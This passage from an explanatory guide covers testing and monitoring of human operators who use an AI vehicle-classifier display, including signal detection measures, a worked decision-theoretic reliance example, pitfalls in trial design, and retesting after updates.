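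An operator who accepts none of the 20 wrong labels has no finite d′, because Z of 0% is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so zero acceptances out of 20 becomes 0.5 ÷ 21, or 2.4%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. The correction pulls extreme results towards the middle, and with only three or four unfamiliar images per operator, it would determine much of the result.

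A low d′ can have several causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists factors that can keep people from detecting signs of a problem, including a badly designed interface, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training. Comparing d′ between the slow and fast sessions would show whether operators do worse under time pressure. If d′ is low even at two vehicles a minute, the display or the training is a more likely cause than the pace.

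### How well the operators could have done

A d′ of 1.70 doesn't show how much room for improvement remains. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. (Ziyang Guo, the lead author, is not the Guo of the 2017 calibration study.) The framework defines reliance as how often the final answer follows the classifier when the operator's own answer differs from the classifier's.

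Take 100 invented disagreements, half by day and half at night, in which one of the two is always right:

| | Classifier right | Operator right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 by day | 45 | 5 |
| 50 at night | 15 | 35 |

Always following the classifier would give 60 right answers, and always following the operator would give 40. The baseline is the higher of the two, 60. An ideal decision-maker who knew these rates would follow the classifier by day and the operator at night, and get 45 + 35 = 80 right answers. The benchmark is therefore 80, with a reliance of 50%.

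Suppose the real operators follow the classifier on 40 of the day images and 20 of the night images, choosing at random within each group. They can expect 64 right answers, and their reliance is 60%. An ideal decision-maker restricted to the same reliance would spend it better, following the classifier on all 50 day images and only 10 night images, and would get 76. The shortfall then splits into two parts, each as a share of the 20 points between baseline and benchmark:

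reliance loss = (80 − 76) ÷ 20 = 20%

discrimination loss = (76 − 64) ÷ 20 = 60%

The operators rely on the classifier slightly too often, but correcting how often they follow it could gain them at most 4 right answers. They lose 12 by following it on the wrong images. A general warning to trust the classifier less would therefore help little, while separate accuracy figures for day and night would address the larger loss. A real trial can score errors by how serious they are instead of counting right answers, so that accepting a military label for a bus is penalized more than mistaking a truck for a car.

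Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in this way. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them over-rely on it. Participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction came closer to the ideal level of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

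The remaining experiment asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so no display could have made the team much better than the AI alone. An organisation can check for this with a small pilot before paying for a full trial, since calculating the benchmark and baseline requires only the operators' unaided answers, the classifier's labels and the correct answers.

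The benchmark is harder to estimate than the example suggests. If every image is different, a program that looks for the best choice on each one can learn the correct answers, which makes the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues calculate that figure as an upper limit. They get a lower limit by grouping similar cases, as the example does with day and night, and checking the result on data held back from the grouping.

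The method also needs an operator's unaided answer to each image. If the display shows the label immediately, the group working without the classifier can supply these answers, though they come from different people than those using the display. The framework assumes that the final answer is either the operator's unaided answer or the classifier's, so it doesn't cover cases where an operator sees the label and chooses a third answer.

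### Results that can mislead

A trial with too few unfamiliar objects can make a dangerous display look safe. If each of 24 operators saw one bus and none accepted the military label, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 12%.

Operators who see an unfamiliar object in one of every five trial images may start looking for them. A second, longer session can check for this by showing unfamiliar objects at the 2% rate found on the road. If each of the 24 operators judges 200 images, 4 of them with unfamiliar objects, the session yields 96 answers about such objects. Because answers from the same operator tend to be similar, these are equivalent to about 74 independent answers, which is enough to detect a rise in acceptance of wrong labels from 30% to 50%.

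Warning the participants can have the same effect. Operators who read in the consent form that the trial concerns "objects the classifier does not know" will behave better than those who get only the normal briefing. The form can instead say that the trial studies how people use the classifier's labels, and testers can explain the planted objects afterwards.

Trust ratings shouldn't count towards the pass mark, because they don't measure performance. If average trust fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with the new display, the drop could be an improvement on a road with many buses.

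The average acceptance rate can hide a serious problem with one kind of object. Suppose that 4 of the 20 unfamiliar objects were buses, and that operators with the new display accepted a military label for 70% of the buses and 20% of everything else. The average is 30%. If operators with the bare label accepted 60% both overall and for buses, the display halved the overall rate but made the worst mistake more common. The average could also hide a poor result in the fast session, or among a few operators who accept everything. The plan should name in advance the few kinds of object and condition that need separate results, because searching every possible subgroup will almost always turn up something alarming by chance.

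### After the display enters service

A successful trial shows how one version of the system performed with particular operators in the conditions tested. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook warns that features of AI systems such as unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and frequent changes to the system make it hard to generalise from particular tests. The organisation therefore has to keep measuring once operators are using the display on duty.

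Overrides are the easiest thing to count, and the trial gives an expected rate to compare them with. At the rates for the new display, operators should override about 194 of every 1,000 labels on the road described earlier: 14 labels on unfamiliar objects, 74 wrong labels on listed vehicles, and 106 correct labels. If the figure drops to 80 after three months, the classifier might have improved, or operators might have stopped checking. If an audit finds that the classifier still gets 118 of every 1,000 labels wrong, operators must be accepting at least 38 wrong labels, even if all 80 overrides were of wrong labels. A rise in overrides is just as ambiguous, since it can follow a decline in accuracy or one embarrassing mistake that made operators wary.

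If the system can withhold labels, the share of objects it labels gives an early sign of change. A fall from 70% to 55% in a week may mean a dirty lens, a sandstorm or a new kind of traffic. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the system still labels unfamiliar objects that get high scores.

Scores also need fresh calibration checks on recent images with independently established labels. Operators' final answers are a risky substitute for those labels, even though they take no extra work to collect, because operators often accept the classifier's label, and any mistakes they accept would count as correct. A random sample like the one used to audit answered images is safer, provided that reviewers label it without seeing the classifier's or the operator's answer.

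Operators will also find uses for the display that nobody planned. An analyst might add up the "personnel carrier" labels to estimate enemy strength, although the total includes mislabelled buses and trucks. Someone might paste a label into a report without its score, or point the system at a camera it was never tested on. Logs can show that a new camera is in use, but the other uses are easier to find by watching people work and asking what they do with the labels. It may be worth testing the useful improvisations separately and changing the display in response to dangerous ones.

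Updates raise the question of how much to test again. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a similar problem for regulators, who must choose between checklists that are simple but may not work and experiments that take a lot of resources. Few organisations could afford a trial with 72 operators after every software release, so it makes sense to match the test to the change:

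| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A different mix of objects on the road | Reweight the existing trial results |
| A new camera or region | Calibration and unlisted objects, then operators if either result is worse |
| Recalibrated scores | Calibration in each condition, then operators if many labels cross a threshold they use |
| New wording or colours on the screen | A small operator trial with planted objects |
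| A retrained classifier or a new list of labels | Everything, including what operators predict the system will do |

A retrained classifier needs the full set of tests even if it is more accurate than the old one. *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) uses a signal detection model to show that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An update that raises accuracy from 90% to 93% could still lead operators to make worse decisions.

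Operators will also have learned where the old version failed. Suppose it was poor at night and reliable by day, and the update fixes the night errors but introduces a few on covered trucks in daylight. Experienced operators will keep checking the night labels, which no longer need it, and accepting the daytime ones. They need to be told about the change and practise on the new mistakes before the updated classifier goes into service.
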